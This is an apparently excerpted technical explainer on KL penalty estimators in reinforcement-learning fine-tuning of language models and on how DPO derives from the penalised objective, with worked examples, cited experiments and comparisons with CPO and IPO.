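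That doesn't hold for all distributions. Amini and colleagues applied the estimators to whole responses from a GPT-2 model they had tuned towards positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses per prompt. With one response per estimate, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 was noisy because the tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that was likely under the original model but very unlikely under the tuned one, which made r enormous. They attribute k3's bias to numerical instability. Since k3 minus k1 is r − 1, the gap of 0.48 means that r averaged about 0.52 in their samples, when its true average should be 1. Sample averages tend to be too low like this when much of the true average depends on very rare responses.

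Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random quantity with its exact average. They still sample the response, but at each position they replace the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. In the example, "Yes" contributes 0.192 nats, and either response starting with "No" contributes 0.192 + 0.294 = 0.486. The average is still 0.368, but the standard deviation falls from 0.98 to 0.14. They prove that the estimator is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1. On the film reviews, it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

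They also used it to train models, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Over five runs per method, both reward and KL varied widely with k1 and much less with the new estimator. They then trained 18 models with each method at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The new estimator produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a KL below 5. Because the classifier is a learned reward, this experiment is closer to preference training than most of the experiments on KL estimators, though GPT-2 is a very small model.

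### A good estimate can have a bad gradient

For monitoring a run, an accurate KL value is enough. Training needs the gradient, written ∇, which is the list of derivatives with respect to the model's weights and determines how to change them so that KL falls. For any estimator k, the gradient of its average has two parts:

∇E[k(y)] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) × ∇log π(y)]

The first part comes from changes in the value of k for a given response, and the second from changes in how often the policy gives that response. If the code puts k in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as given and computes only the first part. If the code subtracts k from the reward, k acts as a fixed score and the update contains only the second part. Whether the missing part matters depends on the estimator.

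For k1, the reference is frozen, so ∇k1 = ∇log π(y). Its average over the policy's responses is

Σ_y π(y) × ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise and no penalty at all, even though k1 is an unbiased estimate of the KL. The reference model doesn't even appear in the gradient. The second part must then be the entire gradient, so subtracting k1 from the reward is correct:

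∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) × ∇log π(y) ]

Differentiating k2 gives exactly the product inside this average, so using k2 in the loss gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. Liu and colleagues present the equivalence between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward as a new result, though Tang and Munos had derived the same gradient for k2 a few months earlier.

For k3 in the loss, the derivative is (1 − r) × ∇log π(y). The 1 averages to zero as before. The r converts an average over the policy into one over the reference, which leaves

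−Σ_y π_ref(y) × ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO's KL term has this form, so its code reports an estimate of the reverse KL while its updates reduce something closer to the forward KL. Tang and Munos call the effect incidental because it comes entirely from the r − 1 term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the average of k3 unchanged but multiplies the effective penalty by λ. Tang and Munos treat the mismatch as a bug and trace it to widely used open-source training code, including the TRL and Open Instruct libraries.

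Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse. The update then follows the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, so part of it pushes the policy away from the reference. Suppose a response has a probability of 50% under the reference but has fallen to 1% under the policy. Subtracting k1 gives this response a bonus of 3.9β, which encourages the policy to produce it more often, whereas subtracting k3 gives it a penalty of 45β, which makes it rarer still.

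The table shows the average effect of each placement on the three responses when training reduces the penalty and ignores reward. A positive figure means the step raises the response's logit, the raw number that softmax converts to a probability.

| Placement | A | B | C | What the step follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | +0.371 | +0.056 | −0.427 | Reverse KL |
| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
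| k3 in loss | +0.300 | −0.050 | −0.250 | Forward KL |
| k3 in reward | +0.071 | +0.106 | −0.177 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

The reverse and forward gradients agree for A and C but differ for B. With a reward in the objective, they also lead to different final policies. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward-KL penalty as β π_ref(y) / (λ − reward(y)), where λ is now the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 1, this policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, compared with 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 under the tilted policy. Switching from the reverse to the forward gradient more than doubles the probability of C, the least likely response under the reference.

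Liu and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the factors that multiply ∇log π(y). For a response that training has made a thousand times more likely, the correct factor is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, but k3's is 0.999 and can never exceed 1. For a response that training has made a thousand times less likely, the correct factor is −6.9 and k3's is −999. So k3 in the loss only weakly discourages responses the policy has come to overuse, and it can cause a very large update when the policy samples a response that has become rare.

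### Whole responses and single tokens

These derivations treat the response as one action, while most code computes the penalty token by token. A token also affects which tokens come later, and the correct gradient includes this effect:

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ_t (Σ_{s≥t} log-ratio_s) × ∇log π(y_t | x, y₁…y_t₋₁) ]

In the gradient of the KL for the full response, each token's log-probability gradient is weighted by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Earlier log-ratios are left out because the token can't change them. If the code applies k2 (half the squared log-ratio) as a loss at each token and adds up the losses, each token is weighted only by its own log-ratio. This gives the right gradient for each next-token distribution taken separately, but it omits the token's effect on later log-ratios, which is part of the gradient for the full response.

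In the example, the full gradient with respect to the logit of "No" is 0.371. The token-level version is 0.301 because it omits the 0.294 nats of divergence that follow "No". Applying k3 at each token combines both errors. The result is a forward KL at each position, averaged over openings from the policy instead of the reference. Tang and Munos note that this isn't part of the gradient of any whole-response divergence. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the full gradient as long as each token's score includes the penalties on later tokens.

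### What happens in training

The comparisons of these placements in larger language models use verifiable-reward training, in which a program checks each answer. This training has no learned reward model, so the comparisons can't show which placement best prevents a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing k1 and k3 in both positions. The researchers first used a toy model that writes strings of zeros and ones. Two adjustable numbers determine how the probability of a one depends on how many ones came before, so the researchers could calculate the exact gradient. In 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, only k1 in the reward had a consistently small bias, while k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

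They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every response came from the current policy.

| Placement | Bias of the gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | None | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero on average, so no penalty | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in reward | Large | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
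| k3 in loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was less affected by the extra noise but still became unstable at β = 1. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about Qwen at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues saw no such damage when they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO at β = 0.5. Its training curves with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from those with no KL term. Both results are compatible with a term that contributes only noise, since the amount of noise training can withstand depends on the model and set-up.

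Shah and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two stable placements on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss for both models. Qwen's average relative improvement was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on the science questions, which were outside its training domain. Llama's was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. The advantage of the correct gradient therefore appeared in both models, but it was not consistently larger outside the training domain. A larger β lowered accuracy for both placements.

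It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from the gradient being correct, because the same β can restrain the model by different amounts under different divergences. Comparing models at equal KL would be a fairer test. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy during training, and say that neither explains the gap. Another of their experiments better supports the gradient explanation. They trained Qwen at β = 0.1 with each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both halves of the gradient formula. k3 in both places beat k3 in the loss alone and did best of all on the science questions, so k3 can work well once its gradient is right.

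Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and found that using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given KL as the correct token-level gradient. They suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the forward and reverse KL were nearly equal.

Their second experiment started with a large divergence. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by reducing the KL between them, with no reward. Using k3 in the loss reduced the divergence only slightly, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The full gradient for whole responses reduced it faster, especially with techniques to reduce the gradient's noise.

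Liu and colleagues also found that, in their GRPO runs, the model stayed closer to the reference with k2 in the loss than with k3. With k2, it also kept slightly higher entropy, and its rewards varied less during training. The choice of gradient therefore probably matters more the further a run moves from its reference.

### When the samples come from an older policy

All of this assumes that each response comes from the policy that training is about to update. To save time, developers often make several updates from one large batch, or generate new responses while earlier ones are still in use for training. The samples then come from an older policy, π_old. Weighting each sample by how much more or less likely it has become corrects the average:

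KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over π_old [ (π(y)/π_old(y)) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Amini and colleagues point out that the samples now come from a fixed distribution, so automatic differentiation of the weighted estimate gives the complete gradient. The weight π/π_old changes as the policy trains, and its derivative adds the part of the gradient that was missing when the unweighted estimate was used in the loss.

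The same technique works for fresh samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) multiplies k3 by the policy's probability divided by a copy of that probability treated as a constant. This factor always equals 1, so it doesn't change the estimate's value, but its derivative changes k3's gradient from that of the forward KL to that of the reverse KL.

The weight for a response is the product of one ratio per token, so it can become extreme when the response is long. If every token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and a few samples can dominate a batch. Shah and colleagues report that developers therefore usually weight each token separately when the penalty is in the reward. This corrects for the change in each token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the tokens before it, so some bias remains.

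When the penalty is in the loss, as in GRPO, most code omits the weights, which Liu and colleagues consider a common mistake. PPO corrects a penalty in the reward along with the rest of the reward, but a separate loss term needs its own correction. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that if the tokens come from any distribution other than the policy being scored, the average of k3 is still non-negative but no longer estimates either direction of KL.

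Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters with deliberately old samples. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at three levels of delay and with β = 0.005. None of the four combinations of estimator and placement has an unbiased gradient for whole responses in this setting, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable. Runs with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no KL term became unstable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, and k1 in the reward again led to higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. So even a biased KL gradient can be useful when the samples are old, provided it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

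### Using more than the sampled token

Sampled estimators use only the probability of the token the policy chose, although both models compute probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Amini and colleagues' estimator uses all of these probabilities. They show that this doesn't change how computing time grows with vocabulary size, but storing the probabilities is a problem. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a 4,000-token response involves 600 million probabilities per model, or about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each.

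Zhang and Ba calculate the exact contribution of the k most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest by sampling one token from the remaining vocabulary. With k = 32, the same response needs only 128,000 top-k probabilities. Setting k to zero gives an ordinary sampled estimate, and setting it to the vocabulary size gives the exact next-token KL.

Adding the two parts gives the right value but the wrong gradient, for much the same reason as before. The derivatives of the token probabilities sum to zero over the whole vocabulary but not over the top k, and the leftover gradient moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. Zhang and Ba cancel this leftover gradient by adding a term whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not. They prove that the corrected estimate has the right average value and the right token-level gradient for any k.

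Zhang and Ba tested the method by training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to answer questions with a search engine, another task with checkable answers. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2% across seven datasets, and replacing the fixed reference with a slowly moving one raised this to 34.8%. Switching from k3 to the top-k estimator raised it further, to 36.4% with reverse KL and 42.3% with forward KL. When they put back the push towards unlikely tokens, reverse KL reached 42.5%. Since reverse KL caught up once it had another source of variety, this suggests forward KL's advantage came largely from keeping the policy more varied.

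These results complicate the case for putting k1 in the reward. Zhang and Ba argue that, for long reasoning with reliable rewards, the KL term should be in the loss and apply to each token separately, even though this isn't the gradient of the original objective. A whole-response penalty penalizes every token for all the divergence that follows, which may have little to do with that token. As evidence, they cite WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty and a moving reference, which averaged only 10.6% on the search task. But this comparison is between complete training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of where the KL term is placed. Shah and colleagues limited their MATH responses to 1,024 tokens, which limits how much noise later tokens can add. Their preference for k1 in the reward may not extend to much longer responses.

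## How does the penalty become the log-ratios in DPO?

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model, new responses during training or an estimate of the KL divergence. But Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the penalised objective, and the penalty appears in the loss only as one log-ratio per response. In Lambert's account, the derivation starts from the tilted policy and works backwards to the rewards, then to the preference pairs.

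### From the tilted policy to a loss

The tilted policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for the policy. DPO uses the same equation to express the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

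So a response's reward is β times its log-ratio, plus a term containing the partition function. That term is still hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

Next comes the Bradley–Terry model. Call the response that a person chose y_w, for "winner", and the one they rejected y_l, for "loser". The probability of that choice is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), and substituting the new expression for each reward gives

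P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β log [π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] + β log Z(x) − β log [π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] − β log Z(x) )

The two log Z terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. They wouldn't cancel if people compared answers to different prompts.

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

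L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

E is the average over the prompts and response pairs in the dataset. The loss is the reward-model loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. For each pair, the code needs only four numbers: the log-probabilities of both responses under the model being trained and under the reference. Because the reference is frozen and the responses never change, the code can compute the two reference log-probabilities once, before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of more than two responses, in which Z cancels in the same way.

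In the running example at β = 1, the tilted policy's log-ratios are 1.441 for C and −0.559 for A. Their difference is 2, the same as the gap between the two rewards. The predicted probability that a person chooses C over A is therefore σ(2) ≈ 0.881. The loss is −ln 0.881 ≈ 0.127 if the person chose C and 2.127 if they chose A.

### The policy as a reward model

The quantity β log [π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward, which the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to. At the optimum in the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441, while the original rewards were 0, 1 and 2. Each implicit reward is lower than the original by β log Z = 0.559, so the differences between them are unchanged.

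Preference data can't determine the constant added to a reward function for each prompt, but DPO fixes it. Multiplying the reference's probabilities by the exponentials of the log-ratios gives the policy's probabilities, which add up to one, so the implicit reward always has Z equal to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of rewards differing only by a constant per prompt contains exactly one reward of this form, provided that β is positive and the reference gives every response some probability. A policy used as the reward model can therefore express any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can, at least if the policy can represent any distribution.

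The implicit reward measures how much training has raised a response's probability relative to its starting value, so a response can have a high implicit reward and still be rare. It also can't rank responses to different prompts, because the missing β log Z term varies by prompt.

### What a training step does

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and the reference doesn't depend on θ, so the gradient of the loss is

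∇L = −β E[ σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)) ]

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient. The part in the second bracket then favours a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong choice. It is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair, 0.5 for an undecided one and close to 0 once the chosen response has a large lead. (An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two responses inside σ. The version in the main text is correct.)

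The reference model appears only in this weight. Without it, the update would raise the probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones regardless of how far the policy had already moved, with no stopping point. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, unlikelihood training, on summarizing Reddit posts, and one of the resulting summaries consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

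At the first step, the policy and the reference are identical, so every log-ratio is zero, every predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair. This is true even when the reference strongly favours the chosen or the rejected response. In the example, the reference gives A fourteen times as often as C, yet a pair with C chosen gets the same weight of 0.5 as a pair with A chosen. The reference affects the loss and the weights only once the policy has moved away from it.

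The coefficient β now determines how far the log-ratios must move to account for a given preference, instead of multiplying a separate penalty. People prefer C to A 88.1% of the time, which requires a difference of 2 in implicit reward. At β = 1, that means a difference of 2 nats between the log-ratios. At β = 0.1, it means 20 nats, which makes the ratio of C's probability to A's almost 500 million times what it was under the reference. A larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference, because a smaller change explains the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

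A larger β also scales up the gradient, which makes the first update larger. The weight then falls sooner, because β multiplies each nat of change in the log-ratios. An optimiser such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, largely removes the increase in update size, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly integrated through the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi specify that the constraint holds only once training reaches the optimal solution. The DPO loss has no term that measures the current policy's KL divergence from the reference model, so its link to the penalty holds only under the conditions that make the tilted policy DPO's optimum.

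### When the two methods share an optimum

A theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the data contain the true frequency of each preference, and that the model is expressive enough to reach the minimum of the loss. Under these assumptions, DPO ends at the same policy as reinforcement learning with the best possible reward model and the same β.

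The frequencies matter because a single label records only which response was chosen, not how probable that choice was. Suppose 1,000 people compare C with A, and 881 choose C. When the difference in implicit reward is 2, each of the 881 labels has a weight of 0.119 in favour of C, and each of the other 119 has a weight of 0.881 in favour of A. Each side adds up to about 105, so the average gradient is zero and the difference stays at 2. If the only label is a choice of C, there is no opposing label to balance it, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as the difference grows. Most datasets have one label per pair, so in practice the difference has to be limited by similar pairs with the opposite label, or by stopping training early.

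A separate reward model has the same problem because it minimises the same loss. If preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, for instance because they are cyclic, both methods fit them as well as a single score per response allows. The Bradley–Terry condition therefore matters more for whether the answer shared by DPO and reinforcement learning reflects what people prefer than for whether the two methods agree.

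When models are limited, DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model can produce different policies, and either method can do better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs examples of both outcomes using policies with very few adjustable parameters. In one, DPO can represent only a constant reward, so it returns the reference unchanged at every β, while reinforcement learning trains the policy to avoid a low-scoring response and does better. In another, the separate reward model fits the preferences more closely than any reward the policy could represent, yet the policy trained on it ends up worse than DPO's. These small artificial cases show that the two methods can differ, but not how large the gap is for a language model with billions of parameters.

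The data must also cover the responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that DPO's solution is proportional to the tilted policy only on responses that the data-collecting policy could have produced. If people in the example compare only A and B, the loss determines the ratio of B's probability to A's, about 0.97, but leaves C's probability undetermined. A policy that gives C 90% of the time and splits the rest between A and B in that ratio achieves the same minimum loss as the tilted policy. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C are enough to determine all three probabilities, even if A and C are never compared directly.

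According to the same paper, a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most capable models. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO needs data covering the responses of every candidate policy, while reinforcement learning, which samples from its own policy as it trains, needs coverage only of the optimal policy's responses. Rafailov and colleagues reduce one source of mismatch by using the model that generated the pairs as the reference. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune another one on the chosen responses.

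Even when two methods have the same optimum, training may not reach it. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier provided both the preference labels and the true reward. They ran several methods with varied settings, 22 runs in all, and plotted reward against KL. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. No policy can earn more reward than a tilted policy at the same average KL, so PPO must have stopped short of the optimum. This is evidence that DPO optimises efficiently, but it doesn't test the equivalence. The more positive text was always labelled as preferred, so the labels didn't have Bradley–Terry frequencies.

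### Must the optimum favour the chosen response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides a further assumption: for every pair in the data, the optimal policy must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The tilted policy may not do so. In logarithms, the earlier formula for the odds between two responses is

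log [π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)] = log [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β

If the reference favours the rejected response strongly enough, the reward gap divided by β is too small to offset that preference. Their main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens in the dataset. When it does, they write, RLHF still balances reward against KL, while DPO optimises only for an advantage relative to the reference.

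The running example falls on either side of their condition, depending on β.

| C compared with A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds under the reference | −2.639 | −2.639 |
| Reward gap divided by β | 2 | 4 |
| Log-odds under the tilted policy | −0.639 | 1.361 |
| Cs for every A | 0.53 | 3.9 |
| Difference in implicit reward | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted preference for C | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Yang and colleagues' condition | Fails | Holds |

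The reference's 14-to-1 odds for A outweigh the human preference for C at β = 1 but not at β = 0.5. The order of A and C changes at β ≈ 0.76.

The last rows of the table cast doubt on the theorem. The implicit rewards differ by 2 and the predicted preference is 0.881 in both columns, because the derivation of DPO never uses the sign of the log-odds. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution is valid regardless of the sign. They say the assumption is needed instead because DPO's loss always falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so its optimum lies at infinity, whereas the optimum of RLHF is finite.

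That is true if every label for the pair favours the same response, but then it is true whether or not their condition holds. With only choices of C in the data, DPO's loss never reaches a minimum at β = 0.5 or at β = 1. With the 881 and 119 labels from before, it reaches its minimum at the tilted policy for both values. The proof that the condition is necessary takes a pair that violates it, shifts a little probability towards the chosen response and shows that the loss falls. This step doesn't use the violation, so the same argument would "prove" that the methods differ on every pair. The proof also gives RLHF the true reward but DPO only one-way labels. A reward model trained on those labels would also widen its reward gap without limit.

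Other parts of the paper support the ordinary equivalence. When Yang and colleagues compare DPO with their own method, they write DPO's optimal log-odds as the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, the same as for RLHF and with no added condition. A later lemma also derives its target from the label frequencies. The "only if" half of the theorem is therefore false under the assumptions that make the "if" half true.

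Yang and colleagues are right about rankings, but they acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected response in these cases. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had pointed out two years earlier that even perfect optimisation can leave a policy ranking some pairs the wrong way round. That paper also found that DPO rarely reverses the reference's ranking, and that the loss must fall much further to do so when the reference strongly favours the rejected response. At β = 1, the loss on a pair with C chosen has to drop from 0.693 to below 0.069 before C becomes more likely than A. Monitoring only the loss can therefore be misleading, because a policy can have a low loss and still favour the rejected response. Lowering β corrects the ranking in the example for both DPO and reinforcement learning.

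Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs in a public preference dataset, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged 0.20, while the reference's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the failure rate is close to the share of pairs in which the reference gave the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one. The measurement is hard to interpret. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies a reward gap of only 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean that people prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were therefore probably on a different scale, and rescaling them would lower the failure rate. The probability of a whole response also falls with every added token, so much of the spread in log-odds may come from differences in length rather than quality.

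Their third point is that the gradient is small when the reference strongly favours the rejected response, and that policies can get stuck in a region where the chosen response has gained ground but remains less likely. The claim about small gradients is wrong at the start of training, when the weight is 0.5 for every pair, but the weight does shrink as training proceeds. In the example at β = 1, it is 0.119 when the policy reaches the tilted optimum and would be 0.067 by the time C and A were equally likely. For a pair with a reference gap of 47 nats at β = 0.1, it would be about 0.009 when the two responses were equally likely. So DPO is slow to reverse strong rankings, and limited training may never reverse them. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Under the penalised objective, the policy should stop before the two responses become equally likely whenever the condition fails,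 so the gradient becomes weak near or beyond the point where training should end.

### Adding a margin for the chosen response

For a developer who wants the chosen response to come out ahead regardless of the reference, the objective itself has to change. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a reward for ranking chosen responses above rejected ones. Its strength is γ, and the loss for one pair becomes

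−log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − γ [1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The subtracted term is a margin by which the chosen response's implicit reward must exceed the other's. It is largest when the reference gives a response low probability. In the example at β = 1, the bracket equals 21.4, so any γ above about 0.030 makes C more likely than A at the optimum. Setting γ to zero gives back DPO. A positive γ moves the policy further from the reference than is optimal under the original reward and penalty, and towards the responses labelled as preferred, even when the labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that stronger adherence to the data may amplify its biases.

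The formula also produces margins that are too large for long responses. If the reference gives a response a log-probability of −100, which is modest for a few paragraphs of text, 1/π_ref is about 10⁴³. No policy could reach the resulting margin at γ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments. The experiments presumably used a rescaled or constant margin, and the paper describes a constant one as the most practical form of the method.

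The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a strong language model judges the trained model's answers against another model's. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. SimPO, a related method, uses no reference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
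| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO came first on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, though its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was small. On Arena-Hard, its 90% confidence interval was just above DPO's but overlapped with SimPO's.

The differences were much larger with a deliberately bad reference. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then used the result as the starting point and reference for training on the remaining pairs. The share of pairs violating their condition rose to 53–60%. DPO's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. These win rates come from a newer judge model, so they aren't comparable with the table. The paper gives no DPO score for the ordinary reference under that judge, so it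 is unclear how much of DPO's weakness the bad reference caused.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, keeping the ordinary reference but replacing its negative log-odds with zero in the DPO loss. That model won 23.9% of comparisons under the newer judge, against 34.0% for CPO, so the size of the margin seems to matter, beyond the removal of negative log-odds. They also derive a variant with a hard constraint on every pair, but they haven't tested it.

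None of these experiments included penalised reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether DPO and RLHF have different optima. They suggest that staying close to a poor reference hurts a policy, and that a margin can help the policy move away from it.

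## Does DPO keep the trained model near its reference?

DPO keeps the model only loosely near its reference, because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in each preference pair, where each log-ratio compares the response's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference. The probabilities of responses outside the data change only indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for all responses and their probabilities must add up to one.

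Suppose the running example has one stored pair, in which someone chose B over A. Two very different policies then have the same DPO loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss at β = 1 | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B gains what A loses | 0.046 | 0.904 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 1.04 |
| A and B both fall | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.903 | 0.018 | 2.50 |

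In the last row, the log-probability of the chosen response, B, has fallen by 1 nat and that of the rejected response by 5, so the margin between them is 4 nats, the same as in the row above. The loss has dropped almost to zero even though B is less likely than before training. The probability that both responses lost has gone to C, which does not appear in any comparison. C is the best response in this example, but the loss would be the same if it were gibberish. Penalised reinforcement learning would sample C from this policy nine times out of ten and subtract 2.89β from its score each time.

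### When one response always wins

Even on its training pairs, DPO does not limit how far the model can move from its reference when every label for a pair favours the same response. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the Bradley–Terry model, which can produce a preference of 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. Dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability however large β is.

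People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small group of labellers often will. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time.

A perfectly fitted reward model would have the same flaw. Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does better in practice because developers regularise reward models, which makes them underfit and keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO drops the reward model and loses this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument.

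Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, changes what the policy maximises. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual objective amounts to maximising the average log-odds of winning a comparison, so raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% is worth slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. IPO instead maximises the probability of winning against responses from the policy that generated the data, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. τ weights the KL penalty as β does in DPO, but the reward now runs from 0 to 1. The optimum is again a tilted policy, and because the reward is bounded, the log-ratios of any two responses differ by at most 1/τ.

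The loss for a stored pair is a squared error with a fixed target:

L_IPO = ( log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

The factor of 2 arises because Azar and colleagues count each label twice, once as "the first response won", with a target of 1/τ, and once in reverse order as "the first response lost", with a target of 0. The best compromise is halfway between them, at 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, training widens the gap until it reaches 5 nats, and the gradient pulls it back if it overshoots. If 881 of 1,000 labels favour one response and the rest favour the other, the gap for an isolated pair settles at 76% of the 5-nat target, or 3.8 nats.

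Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and one is always preferred. DPO converges to giving the preferred response 100% of the time at every value of the coefficient τ. IPO gives it 51% of the time at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, so under IPO the coefficient controls the distance from the reference. Azar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained a policy over three actions with one label for each pair. DPO converged to the top action at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. They left tests on language models to later work.

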